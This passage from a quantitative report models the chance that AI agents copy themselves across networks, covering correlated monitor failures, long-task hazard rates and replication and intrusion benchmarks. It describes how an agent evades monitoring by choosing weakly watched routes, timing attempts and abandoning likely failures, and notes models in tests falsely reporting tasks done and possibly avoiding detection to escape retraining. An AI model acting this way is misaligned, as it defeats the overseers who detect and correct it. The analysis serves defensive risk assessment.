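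Errors in the inputs also multiply. If each of the five products in the first table could be 1.5 times too high or too low, and all the errors went the same way, the true answer could be anywhere from 0.4% to 25% instead of 3.3%. Comparisons between defences are less sensitive to these errors. Halving the miss rate at one step halves the result of the basic formula whatever the other nine numbers are, so an analyst can work out by what factor a monitor would reduce the result without knowing how likely the attack is to succeed.

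## When the steps are not independent, and when the agent adapts

When the steps are linked, multiplying average success rates from separate tests gives a result that is too low or too high, depending on the link.

### Shared skill

Suppose half of all agents pass each of five steps with a probability of 0.9, and the other half with a probability of 0.3. Anyone who tests the steps separately, with a fresh sample of agents each time, will measure an average of 0.6 at every step and multiply:

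$$0.6^5 = 7.8\%$$

The true figure is the average of what the two groups achieve over the whole chain:

$$\tfrac12\,(0.9^5) + \tfrac12\,(0.3^5) = 29.6\%$$

The product is too low by a factor of almost four because it uses the average agent's success rate even for an agent that has passed four steps, which is almost certainly skilled. The table shows the agents that remain.

| Step | Skilled agents among those that reach it | Share that pass |
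|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 90% | 84% |
| 4 | 96% | 88% |
| 5 | 99% | 89% |

The last column shows the true transition rates, and their product is 29.6%. The rates rise along the chain, even though no agent improves, because the less skilled agents drop out.

The error always has this direction when one hidden factor helps at every step. If $S$ is an agent's success probability per step and $E$ stands for the average over agents, then

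$$E[S^n] \ge (E[S])^n$$

with equality only if all agents are equally skilled. The steps need not be equally hard. Let $Z$ be the hidden factor and $f_i(Z)$ the probability of passing step $i$. As long as no $f_i$ falls when $Z$ rises,

$$E\Bigl[\prod_i f_i(Z)\Bigr] \ge \prod_i E[f_i(Z)]$$

Success at different steps can also be correlated because of the target. A neglected network tends to have old software, weak passwords and unread logs together, so an agent that gets in has probably found a network where the later steps are easy too. Success rates at different steps also tend to rise together across model versions, which adds to the correlation.

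Multiplying the average success rates of the steps gives too high a result if agents that are good at one step tend to be bad at the next. Suppose half of the agents pass the first step with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.3, and the other half do the reverse. The average for each step is 0.6, so multiplying gives a 36% chance of passing both, but the actual chance is 27%.

Hidden differences also make retries less useful than the usual formula implies. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and solved the rest some of the time. If it solved each task in the last third half the time, its average success rate would be 50%, and three independent attempts at that rate would solve 87.5% of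 the tasks. The agent would actually solve only 62.5% in three attempts, because more attempts don't help with the tasks it never solves.

This pattern appears in METR's data. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reports their finding that 83% of model-task pairs gave the same result on every run, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. A shared factor raises the probability of completing a chain, in which every step has to work, and lowers the probability that at least one of many attempts succeeds. The 49% calculated in the previous section for twenty independent campaigns is too high if all twenty face the same obstacle.

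### Common causes among detectors

Monitors can fail together in the same way. Two monitors that each miss 10% of attacks jointly miss 1% if their misses are independent. Reliability engineers, who met this problem with backup equipment in nuclear plants, often use the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction $\beta$ of each component's failures comes from a cause that disables all the components at once, and that the rest are independent. With a miss rate $m$ of 10% and a tenth of misses shared,

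$$P(\text{both miss}) = \beta m + \bigl((1-\beta)\,m\bigr)^2 = 0.01 + 0.0081 \approx 1.8\%$$

More monitors soon stop helping.

| Monitors | All miss, if independent | All miss, if a tenth of misses are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |

The joint miss rate cannot fall below $\beta m$, which is 1% here. If a defender already has three monitors, adding a fourth would barely lower it, but halving the shared fraction would cut it to about 0.6%.

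$\beta$ is hard to measure. Nuclear engineers estimate it from records of equipment failures, but an attack that every monitor missed leaves no record, so an estimate based on a company's own alerts will be too low. The defender has to stage attacks and count how many get past each combination of monitors. Without these tests, the individual miss rates only narrow the joint miss rate of two such monitors to between 0% and 10%.

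Monitors may fail together for easily identified reasons, such as reading the same log, depending on the same configuration file or using the same language model to judge what they see. But they can also fail together when they share no parts and were built separately. John Knight and Nancy Leveson demonstrated this for ordinary software in 1986. Students at two universities, working separately from a common specification, wrote 27 versions of a program that decided from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test inputs. The versions were individually reliable, and 23 of them were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs at least two versions failed together, roughly ten times as many as independent errors would have produced.

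Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published an explanation the year before: some inputs are harder than others, for everyone. Let $\theta$ be the probability that a program written by a randomly chosen team fails on a given input. Two teams working separately both fail on a random input with probability

$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

so they fail together more often than independence predicts unless all inputs are equally hard. Applied to monitors, suppose that 90% of attacks are easy to spot, with a 5% chance that any one monitor misses them, and 10% are hard, with a 55% chance. Each monitor misses 10% overall. Two monitors built by separate teams jointly miss about 3.3%, more than three times the independent figure, although nothing connects them except the difficulty of the attacks.

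The same reasoning suggests combining monitors that work on different principles. The covariance of their miss rates then replaces the variance in the formula, and it can be negative, whereas the variance for two monitors of the same kind cannot. For example, a monitor for very large file transfers and one for unexpected load on graphics processors may tend to miss different attacks. If the attacks that one tends to miss are ones the other tends to catch, both will miss the same attack less often than if their misses were independent.

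A common cause can also link the attack to a failed recovery. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, considers an organisation that runs one AI agent on developers' laptops, on the servers that build its software and in cloud administration. A weakness in that agent exposes all three places at once. If the agent's credentials also give access to the backups, the same event can cause the damage and defeat the recovery. Multiplying the probability of damage by the probability of failed recovery, as if the two were independent, would then greatly understate the risk.

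### An agent that chooses its route and its moment

So far, agents have met steps and monitors at random. An agent that can choose its route can evade detection more often. Suppose there are three routes to computing power, and monitoring misses the agent 20%, 50% and 80% of the time. A tester who assigns agents to routes at random will report an average miss rate of 50%. An agent that knows which route has the weakest monitoring will take it and go undetected 80% of the time. If the defender then improves the best monitor so that it misses 10% instead of 20%, the reported average falls to about 47%, but the agent's chance of going undetected stays at 80%.

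Averages therefore make the defender look safer than it is, by an amount that depends on how much the agent knows. An agent with no information faces the average miss rate, and one with wrong information may do worse. An analyst who cannot tell how much the agent knows can apply the worst-case rule for alternative routes and use the highest miss rate.

An agent can also improve its odds by choosing when to act. Suppose an attempt has a 2% chance of success on half of all occasions and a 20% chance on the other half, and that a failed attempt ends the campaign. An agent that acts on the first occasion succeeds 11% of the time. One that can recognise a favourable occasion and wait for it succeeds 20% of the time. Waiting is risky, because the agent may lose its access or the defender may find it. A test in which researchers tell the agent to start immediately will not measure the effect of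 waiting.

An agent can also abandon attempts that look likely to fail. The defender then sees fewer alerts, even though the remaining attempts are more dangerous on average. A fall in alerts could therefore mean that agents are trying less often or that they are choosing their attempts better. Abandoned attempts can also be good for the defender, because monitoring that deters an agent prevents an attack without detecting one, a benefit that the product formula does not include.

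### Learning by the agent, and alerts that raise vigilance

Steps can also change one another's probabilities directly. An agent that has broken into one machine may learn how the organisation names its servers, which software it uses and which accounts exist. Suppose an agent passes each of five steps 60% of the time when researchers test them separately, but what it learns in a real attempt raises its success rate by five percentage points at each later step:

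$$0.60 \times 0.65 \times 0.70 \times 0.75 \times 0.80 = 16\%$$

The separate tests imply 7.8%, about half of that.

The defender also learns, since an alert that doesn't stop the attack may still lead analysts to look more closely at what happens next. Suppose that at each step the defender stops 20% of attempts outright, and another 20% continue but leave a warning. After a warning, the defender stops 40% of attempts at every later step. The agent can get through all five steps either by never leaving a warning or by leaving one and surviving the closer attention at any remaining steps.

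$$0.6^5 + 5 \times 0.2 \times 0.6^4 = 21\%$$

Without the effect of warnings, the figure would be $0.8^5$, or 33%. Ignoring the agent's learning makes replication look too hard, while ignoring warnings makes it look too easy. The two errors largely cancel in this example, but they may not in others. The chance of completing the chain without being stopped is 2.5% based on separate tests and 3.4% when both effects are included. If analysts investigate every warning slowly or not at all, the agent benefits from learning while warnings add little to its risk of being stopped.

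### Models that include these effects

A Bayesian attack graph extends the attack tree to shared causes. Each node is a condition, such as "the agent controls machine B", and arrows run to it from the conditions that affect it. The model multiplies the probability of each condition given the conditions immediately before it:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \prod_i P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ indicates whether condition $i$ holds, and its parents are the nodes with arrows leading to it. A common cause is a node with arrows to several others. The agent's skill can also be a node, even though nobody observes it.

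The graph also lets a defender revise the probabilities as evidence arrives. In the first example, an agent that has passed two steps is 90% likely to be skilled, so the defender should raise the estimated chance that it passes the third step from 60% to 84%. The same rule applies to alerts. An alert raises the odds of an attack in proportion to how much more often it occurs during an attack than when there is none.

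To build such a graph, an analyst needs a map of the system and, for each node, a probability for every combination of its parents' states. A node with five yes-or-no parents requires 32 probabilities. Few come from observation, and analysts often derive them from public severity scores for software flaws, which rate how easy a flaw is to exploit, not how often an attempt succeeds. The basic graph also treats the attacker's choices as fixed probabilities, so it doesn't show how an agent would respond to a new monitor.

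An attack-defence tree adds the defender's countermeasures to an attack tree, along with the attacker's possible moves against each of them. If a step works with probability $a$, a countermeasure stops it with probability $d$, and the attacker disables that countermeasure with probability $c$, the step succeeds with probability

$$a\,\bigl(1 - d\,(1-c)\bigr)$$

With $a$ at 0.5 and $d$ at 0.8, the countermeasure cuts the probability of success from 50% to 10%. If the attacker can disable it half the time, the probability rises to 30%. The analyst must count a countermeasure only once even if it protects several steps, as with any shared action. The method needs a list of both sides' actions with a probability or cost for each, and in its simplest form it does not model learning or the order of events.

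Attacker-defender games represent choice itself. Suppose a monitoring team can watch only one of two routes at a time and stops 80% of attempts on the one it watches. Unwatched, the first route works 60% of the time and the second 30%. If the team always watches the first, the agent takes the second and succeeds 30% of the time. If the team chooses at random and watches the first route three quarters of the time, both routes work 24% of the time and the agent gains nothing by choosing between them:

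$$0.6\,(1 - 0.8 \times 0.75) = 0.3\,(1 - 0.8 \times 0.25) = 24\%$$

Any other split leaves one route above 24%. This result holds only if the agent doesn't know which route the team is watching at the time, though it may know the split.

In *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience*, Li and Zhu (2025) apply games of this general kind to attacks in which both sides use AI agents. They argue that the attacker's kill chain then becomes tied to a matching defensive chain, since each side observes the other and adjusts. Malware detection already works this way. Defenders train a detector, attackers change their software until it gets through, and defenders retrain the detector, so a miss rate measured in one round does not carry over to the next.

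Li and Zhu state that AI agents do not inherently favour attackers or defenders, but often amplify an existing imbalance in which an attacker needs to succeed only once and a defender must succeed every time. That imbalance applies across repeated attempts, not to the steps within a single attempt.

A game-theoretic model needs more inputs than the other models: each side's options, what it knows when it acts, and its goals. An AI agent's goals are hard to determine. The example above avoids this problem by assuming that the agent cares only about success. If the agent also wants to avoid detection, for instance because its developer would retrain it, the best monitoring schedule changes, and nobody has measured how strong that preference is.

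Some conclusions do not require probabilities. Matsuoka draws the possible routes to harm as a graph and looks for cut sets, which are combinations of controls that together block every route. A complete cut set works however the steps depend on each other, provided that the controls hold and the graph includes every route. He applies this to hidden malicious instructions in AI agents, where scanning a model before release does not block every route because someone can plant instructions in the agent's memory afterwards. He also does not assume that success rates transfer from one experiment to another, and he treats a path assembled from separately demonstrated steps as hypothetical until a single observation covers the whole path.

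Matsuoka also calculates how dependence between types of machine affects spread. If a copy on either of two types makes an average of 0.5 new copies on its own type and 0.8 on the other, the spread would die out on either type alone, but across both types each copy makes an average of 1.3 new ones. In Matsuoka's own two-type example, neither type could sustain the spread alone, but together they produced a growth factor of 1.092 per generation. Isolating the agents and limiting what persists in their memory reduced the growth factor to 0.381.

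### Is the risk of failure constant over a long task?

A replication attempt is one long task, so data on how AI agents fail as tasks get longer are a partial check on the independence assumption. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to do it, and summarises an agent's ability by its time horizon. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the agent's predicted success rate is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it is 80%.

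Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, provided it has not failed already. Statisticians call this a constant hazard. Success then decays like a radioactive isotope, and the 50% horizon $T_{50}$ is the agent's half-life:

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

Setting $S(t)$ to 0.8 and solving for $t$ gives the 80% horizon:

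$$T_{80} = T_{50}\,\frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32\,T_{50}$$

The model is the product formula with one-minute steps that all have the same chance of success, so doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. Three stretches that each have an 80% chance of success will all succeed $0.8^3$, or about 51%, of the time, so the 50% horizon should be about three times the 80% horizon. The model leaves out hidden skill and learning, because it assumes that an agent's progress so far is no evidence about its chances in the next minute.

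Measured gaps between the 50% and 80% horizons are larger than threefold. Ord compared the model with METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and judged that noise could explain the difference. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original study, reported an 80% horizon four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. The later figures below come from METR's data file, as reproduced in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

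| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard, predicted | | | 3.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |

The ratio for Opus 4.6 is probably exaggerated. Its 50% horizon has a confidence interval from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, and METR (2026) found two distortions when it analysed its own modelling choices. Occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% one. Errors in the estimates of human working time have a similar effect. METR corrected for those errors under four different curves, with and without the tasks whose details are public, and the resulting ratios range from about 4.4 to 6.0, still above 3.1.

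Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, which accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, whose shape parameter $k$ is 1 for a constant hazard and below 1 for a falling one. His estimates were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, compared with 0.37 for humans. A value of 0.6 implies that the 80% horizon is 6.6 times shorter than the 50% horizon, which is close to the measured gaps. The choice of curve matters most for attempts well beyond an agent's 50% horizon. On a task four times that length, a constant hazard predicts a 6% chance of success, and the Weibull curve predicts 20%.

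But a falling hazard across many tasks does not show that the hazard falls within any one of them. Ord had already raised this in a footnote to his 2025 essay. If some tasks are harder per minute than others, attempts at the hard ones fail early and the longer successes come mostly from easy ones, just as skilled agents came to dominate the later steps in the first table. Zhao proves that when METR's fitted curve has an 80% horizon less than a quarter as long as the 50% horizon, as it does for the three newest models in the table, a falling, constant or rising hazard within each task could have produced the curve.

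Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard is constant. If it is, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed as often as one run of an equally difficult two-hour task, and this holds after averaging over tasks of different difficulty. If both runs succeed more often than that, the hazard rises as the task goes on. Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no evidence of a falling hazard. In the main analysis of the larger data release, the results for nine of the ten most capable models pointed to a rising hazard, but none of the ten models' results did when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had actually timed.

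The test also assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao checked this with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each answer feeds the next calculation. An open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps began a 48-step task. For a second model, gpt-oss-20b, the success rate on the first 48 steps was 32 percentage points lower when the task had 96 steps instead of 48. The largest part of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers that the models had to read. If a task is scored only at the end, this effect can't be told apart from a hazard that rises along the way.

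The time a step takes a human may also be a poor measure of its failure risk. Nguyen and Fithian found that the difficulty of a task for AI hardly changes between two and 30 minutes of human time, and then rises steadily. These data do not support assuming that a ten-minute step of replication has ten times the failure risk of a one-minute step.

Zhao's experiment suggests that multiplying success rates from steps tested separately could overstate an agent's chances of replicating, the opposite of the effect of shared skill. The agent may succeed less often on a step in the middle of a long attempt than on the same step tested alone. This effect may not build up from one hop to the next. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct answer to step 24 and asked for the remaining 24 steps as a new task, its error rate fell back to about the level of a short task. A new copy that starts without its predecessor's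 long record may likewise begin its hop with a lower error rate. But arithmetic chains are very different from breaking into computers, and the copy would lose whatever its predecessor had learned.

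## Tests of single steps and of long attack sequences

Most published success rates for replication come from tests of its separate steps. The broadest set of these tests is *RepliBench*, which the AI Security Institute released in 2025. *RepliBench* adapts fault tree analysis, a method engineers use to trace a breakdown to the component failures behind it. It treats autonomous replication as the event to explain and divides it into smaller and smaller abilities until they can be tested. The benchmark has 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families across four domains. Agents attempt them in a sealed environment, with simulated versions of outside services such as cloud providers where possible.

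| Domain | Example of a task | How the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Copy a model's weights to another server past security measures of varying strength | Struggled with the more realistic defences |
| Obtaining resources | Open a cloud account, including simulated email and text-message checks | Did well on providers' websites and with cryptocurrency, but failed the identity check |
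| Replicating onto compute | Set up copies on a network of machines, each able to do the same in turn | Struggled |
| Persistence | Build a system for controlling many machines, to a fixed specification | Struggled to set up robust, lasting deployments |

The institute tested seven models and charted the results of the five best. None could perform every component of replication. The strongest model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families. When only the hardest variants were counted, that number fell to nine.

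According to the institute, a model probably needs to be able to do all of these tasks to replicate, but one that can might still fail to put them together. Whether a model needs all of them depends on how it replicates. The institute names three main obstacles for the models of the time: identity checks, realistic defences around weights, and lasting deployments. Only the third applies to an open-weight model that hijacks its machines.

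Models also failed some tasks for reasons other than lack of ability. They sometimes reported a task as complete without having done anything, refused after noticing that the environment was simulated, or skipped parts that seemed ethically dubious. Measured success rates therefore understate what the models could achieve if they tried.

### From ten attempts to one

The institute reports its results as pass@10, the probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, a pass@10 of 50% means that

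$$1-(1-p)^{10} = 0.5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.5^{1/10} \approx 6.7\%$$

A model can therefore pass the 50% mark on a family of tasks while failing more than nine attempts in ten.

The figure of 6.7% also assumes that all tasks in the family are equally hard. At the other extreme, the model might always solve half of the tasks and never solve the rest. Its pass@10, averaged over the family, and its single-attempt success rate would then both be 50%. A pass@10 of 50% therefore implies only that the single-attempt rate is between 6.7% and 50%.

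An analyst who puts such a score into a chain also has to decide how many attempts the agent gets. The table shows results for a chain of five steps, assumed to be independent, each with a pass@10 of 50%. The last two rows use the retry formula, in which the agent keeps trying until it succeeds or the defender detects it.

| Assumption | Chance of passing one step | Chance of passing five |
|---|---|---|
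| One attempt per step, tasks equally hard | 6.7% | 0.00013% |
| One attempt per step, half the tasks always solved and half never | 50% | 3.1% |
| Ten attempts per step, none detected | 50% | 3.1% |
| Unlimited attempts, 5% of them detected, tasks equally hard | 57% | 6.2% |
| Unlimited attempts, 20% of them detected, tasks equally hard | 25% | 0.1% |

The same benchmark score is compatible with results that differ by a factor of more than 40,000. To choose between them, an analyst would need the number of successes on each task and some evidence about the consequences of a failure. Every benchmark attempt starts in a fresh environment, but outside the laboratory, a failed attempt to open an account may block the next one.

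### Rising scores

Few scores have been published since the institute reported a rise from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The tracking site TakeOverBench lists a *RepliBench* score of 68% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and marks the entry as not updated for 13 months. The published scores are therefore for models far behind those of late 2026.

A chain of steps magnifies a rise of this size. If five independent steps each had a success rate of 5%, an agent would complete all five about once in three million attempts. At 60% each, it would do so 7.8% of the time. A twelvefold improvement per step therefore raises the success rate of the whole sequence almost 250,000-fold. This is only an illustration, since the institute's scores are averages over tasks, not single-attempt rates for five particular steps. But it shows why agents can fail every end-to-end test for years while component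 scores climb steadily, and then start to succeed within a model generation or two.

### Copying with the target already open

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether AI systems could copy themselves. In their first study, from December 2024, they gave two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, a harness and the goal of replicating. The Llama system produced a live, separate copy in 50% of trials and the Qwen system in 90%. In a larger follow-up study in 2025, Pan, Dai and colleagues judged 11 of 32 AI systems capable of self-replication. One of these used a model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer.

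Both results concern one part of the tree, installing and running the copy. The agents could already reach their own weights, and the researchers had given them access to the place where the copy would go, so the first two success rates in the product formula are set to one. The figure of 11 in 32 is a share of systems, not of attempts, so it cannot be used as a transition rate.

A common criticism of such tests is that they don't measure whether a copy survives. A test would still count a success if an administrator found the unfamiliar model on a server the next morning and deleted it. The reproduction number depends on both how often a model copies itself and how long each copy keeps running, and the Fudan studies measured only the first. The AI Security Institute made a related point when it introduced RepliBench, saying that earlier work had tested parts of the problem, such as moving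 weights between machines or starting a basic successor, but had left much of the rest unmeasured.

That criticism limits what the studies prove about rogue replication, but the result still matters because systems built on freely available models could already complete the installation step in 2024.

### Replication on household devices

All of these tests used computers that could comfortably run a language model. Such computers are scarce on the open internet. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026), of the AI company Anthropic, examined whether cheap household devices could be used instead. They did separate experiments on running a model, installing it and spreading it.

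For the first, the researchers used 15 off-brand Android TV boxes. *Claude团队又搞事*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that each box cost $55 and had four gigabytes of memory. A model of 26 billion parameters does not fit on one box, so the researchers put two of its layers on each. The boxes passed intermediate results over a local network and together produced 0.39 tokens, or fragments of words, per second.

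The researchers split the model themselves, so this experiment shows that the hardware can run a model but doesn't show that an agent could arrange it. The model also runs so slowly that an agent that needed to write 10,000 tokens of reasoning and commands to make its next copy would take about seven hours. Zhou and Freeman therefore expect such a population to double over days. But the supply of machines is large. The Kimwolf botnet infected more than two million devices at its peak, many of them TV boxes of this kind. At 15 devices per copy, that is enough for about 133,000 copies.

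The second experiment tested only the installation step. Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, had to get another small model running on nine types of hardware, including a Mac, a gaming graphics card and a single-board computer. It succeeded on eight, which again counts types of hardware, not attempts. According to 华尔街见闻, the same model's success rate on unfamiliar devices began at 45%.

That rate rose when the agent could learn from its predecessors. Whenever an agent got stuck, the harness started a new one and gave it the old one's notes on errors and on what it had already tried. Over six generations, the success rate reached 61% to 84% without further training. A replica that carries such notes would keep some of what its predecessor had learned, so a fixed transition rate would understate the success of later hops. Letting the small model consult a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.8,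 did not help, because the small model could not formulate useful questions.

The third experiment combined the steps. Eight cloud machines behind a firewall ran software that imitates an Android device, and the agent began on one of them. It had to find the others, enter them, transfer the files, start the model and launch the next generation. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, spread to all eight machines in four of five trials and to seven in the fifth. Across the five trials, it reached about 97% of the available targets, whether or not the starting machine is counted.

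No other open-weight model in the test completed the cycle. Zhou and Freeman found that models of 30 billion parameters or fewer can already do many of the individual steps but make mistakes when combining them into a full sequence. Similarly, in Zhao's arithmetic chains, a model got the same steps wrong more often when they were part of a longer task. So for small models, multiplying the success rates from tests of single steps would probably overestimate the chance of completing the whole sequence.

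### The objections to Anthropic's study

Zhou and Freeman concluded from these results that small models may be months away from replicating on household devices. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, replied that the experiments contained no self-replication, no hacking and no agency, and that the set-up was engineered to succeed. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of the technology news site The Register. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, was more receptive and called the post a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

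Zhou and Freeman had acknowledged two of the main limits in the post. Every emulated device had an open port that required no login, so they describe their result as an upper bound on real-world success. The devices were also too small to run the model that directed the copying, so it ran on a separate server.

Kurtzer is right about self-replication by a strict definition. GLM-5.2 did the work but installed Llama 3.1 8B, a far weaker model. The installed model did not direct the attack, and switching off the separate server would have ended the spread. The experiment therefore did not test the last subgoal of the tree, in which the copy itself repeats the steps. Kurtzer is also largely right about hacking, because the open port made the break-in almost certain to succeed.

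The other open-weight models faced the same open ports and failed, so the remaining steps were hard enough to distinguish between models. The criticism that the set-up was engineered to succeed is therefore overstated. Because researchers told the agent to spread, the experiment measured its capability and gives no evidence about whether it would try to spread without being told to.

The forecast is less certain than the measurements. It assumes that small models keep improving at their historical rate, in which case one would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. The researchers call this date a rough estimate. A small model that reached that level would have passed only the simplified test. It would still have to break into devices with some protection and then run on hardware as slow as the TV boxes.

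### Attack sequences on simulated networks

Tests of computer intrusion have gone further in joining steps, under conditions that are harder in some respects. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates the hacking abilities of AI models, reports one model's results on both short challenges and full attacks. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 short, well-defined challenges at least once. On scenarios that required a full attack, with planning and recovery from failures, its average success rate was 59%, up from 27% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

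The 91% figure counts a short challenge as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, while the 59% figure is an average over attempts, the same mismatch as with pass@10. The average success rate on the short challenges would be lower than 91%, perhaps much lower, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure the difficulty added by joining the steps.

The AI Security Institute builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, in which an agent is given a goal and must work through the whole network, choosing its own steps. *How do frontier AI agents perform in multi-step cyber-attack scenarios?* reports the institute's tests of seven models on two of these ranges. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company, and the other simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. With a limit of ten million tokens, GPT-4o, from 2024, completed an average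 of 1.7 of the 32 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed an average of 9.8.

In the institute's later tests, performance kept improving up to 100 million tokens, the most anyone tried, according to DEV Community, a site for programmers. Extra tokens let an agent make more attempts at whatever step is blocking it, so a transition rate measured on a range already includes retries. The rate applies only to the token allowance used in the test and to a network where nobody responds to the failed attempts.

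In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average but finished only three of ten runs. If every step had the same transition rate, an average of 22 steps would imply a rate of about 97.6% per step, and only 46% of runs would reach the end. The observed 30% may be lower because a few late steps are unusually hard, but ten runs are too few to rule out chance.

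The Last Ones was easier to attack because its builders had planted a route through the network and its defences were weak. The model did not complete the industrial range.

### The Zero Energy range

The institute's next major range, Zero Energy, has no planted route. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The institute expected the range to remain difficult for some time.

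The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that both OpenAI models solved Zero Energy in every run they completed, with no human help.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its ranges before. Zero Energy's builders had not deliberately included any routes into it, so an analyst drawing an attack tree from its design documents would have found none to list.

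The conditions favoured the models in several ways. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking. The range had automated security controls but no team watching and responding. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. The models had no login details but started roughly where an intruder with an existing foothold would.

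Because of the error, the runs measure movement through a network but not entry into it. In a chain model, the result is the success rate given a foothold, so the analyst needs a separate rate for gaining one. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version, which would supply both rates.

Two other conditions are harder to assess. Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems and no real users. A smaller network is quicker to search but has fewer ways in, and real users make mistakes that an intruder can exploit. The models also had no internet access. The institute regards its results as a lower bound on what the models can do.

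In replication, breaking into a company's network is one part of stealing a closed model's weights or hijacking machines to run the copy on. None of the successful runs required the model to install a copy of itself or keep that copy running.

### When success rates approach one

If an agent completes every step it reaches, only the miss rates remain in the product formula. In the earlier five-step example, the chance of finishing unnoticed would rise from 3.3% to 33% with the same monitors, because the agent's own failures would no longer stop nine out of ten attempts. To get back to 3.3% by monitoring alone, the defender would have to catch half of the attempts at each step instead of a fifth.

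The evidence does not yet show that any success rate is exactly 100%. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would still have a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve of twelve runs. The difference matters in a long chain, because an agent that passes each stage with a probability of 78% completes five stages in 29% of attempts, compared with 95% if the probability is 99%. Within a single sequence, however, a high end-to-end success rate implies that the transition rates are high on average. If an agent finishes a twenty-step attack 78% of the time, its transition rates must average about 98.8%, including retries.

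Completion time can still improve after the success rate reaches its maximum. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have the same perfect record on Zero Energy, but the newer model is almost three times as fast. Suppose a defender watching the network has a constant detection rate and would take a day on average to notice an intruder.

| Run | Time to finish | Chance of finishing unseen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, median | 42.6 hours | 17% |
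| GPT-6.2 Astra, median | 15.4 hours | 53% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, fastest | 5.3 hours | 80% |

A benchmark that records only success or failure would show no progress from one model to the next, even though the chance of escaping this defender triples. The gain is smaller if detection depends on what the agent does rather than how long it takes. An agent that runs the same thousand suspicious commands in a third of the time leaves the same thousand log entries, although the defender has less time to read them.

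Some success rates also depend on the agent's environment, however skilled the agent is. An agent cannot find a reachable server with enough memory if none exists, and a well-run identity check may reject a perfect forgery because the name on it matches no record. The Fudan tests, Anthropic's emulated devices, and Air and colleagues' end-to-end runs all supplied the target, so they did not test these limits. For an open-weight model in particular, the remaining uncertainty about success therefore shifts from the agent's ability to how many suitable machines are exposed and how long a copy lasts on one before somebody removes it.

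## Experiments in which copies make further copies

Most of the tests described so far ended once a copy was running. For a population to grow, the copy also has to reach another machine, break in and install a copy of its own. Two studies from 2026 tested this cycle. Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI security research group, published the first in May.

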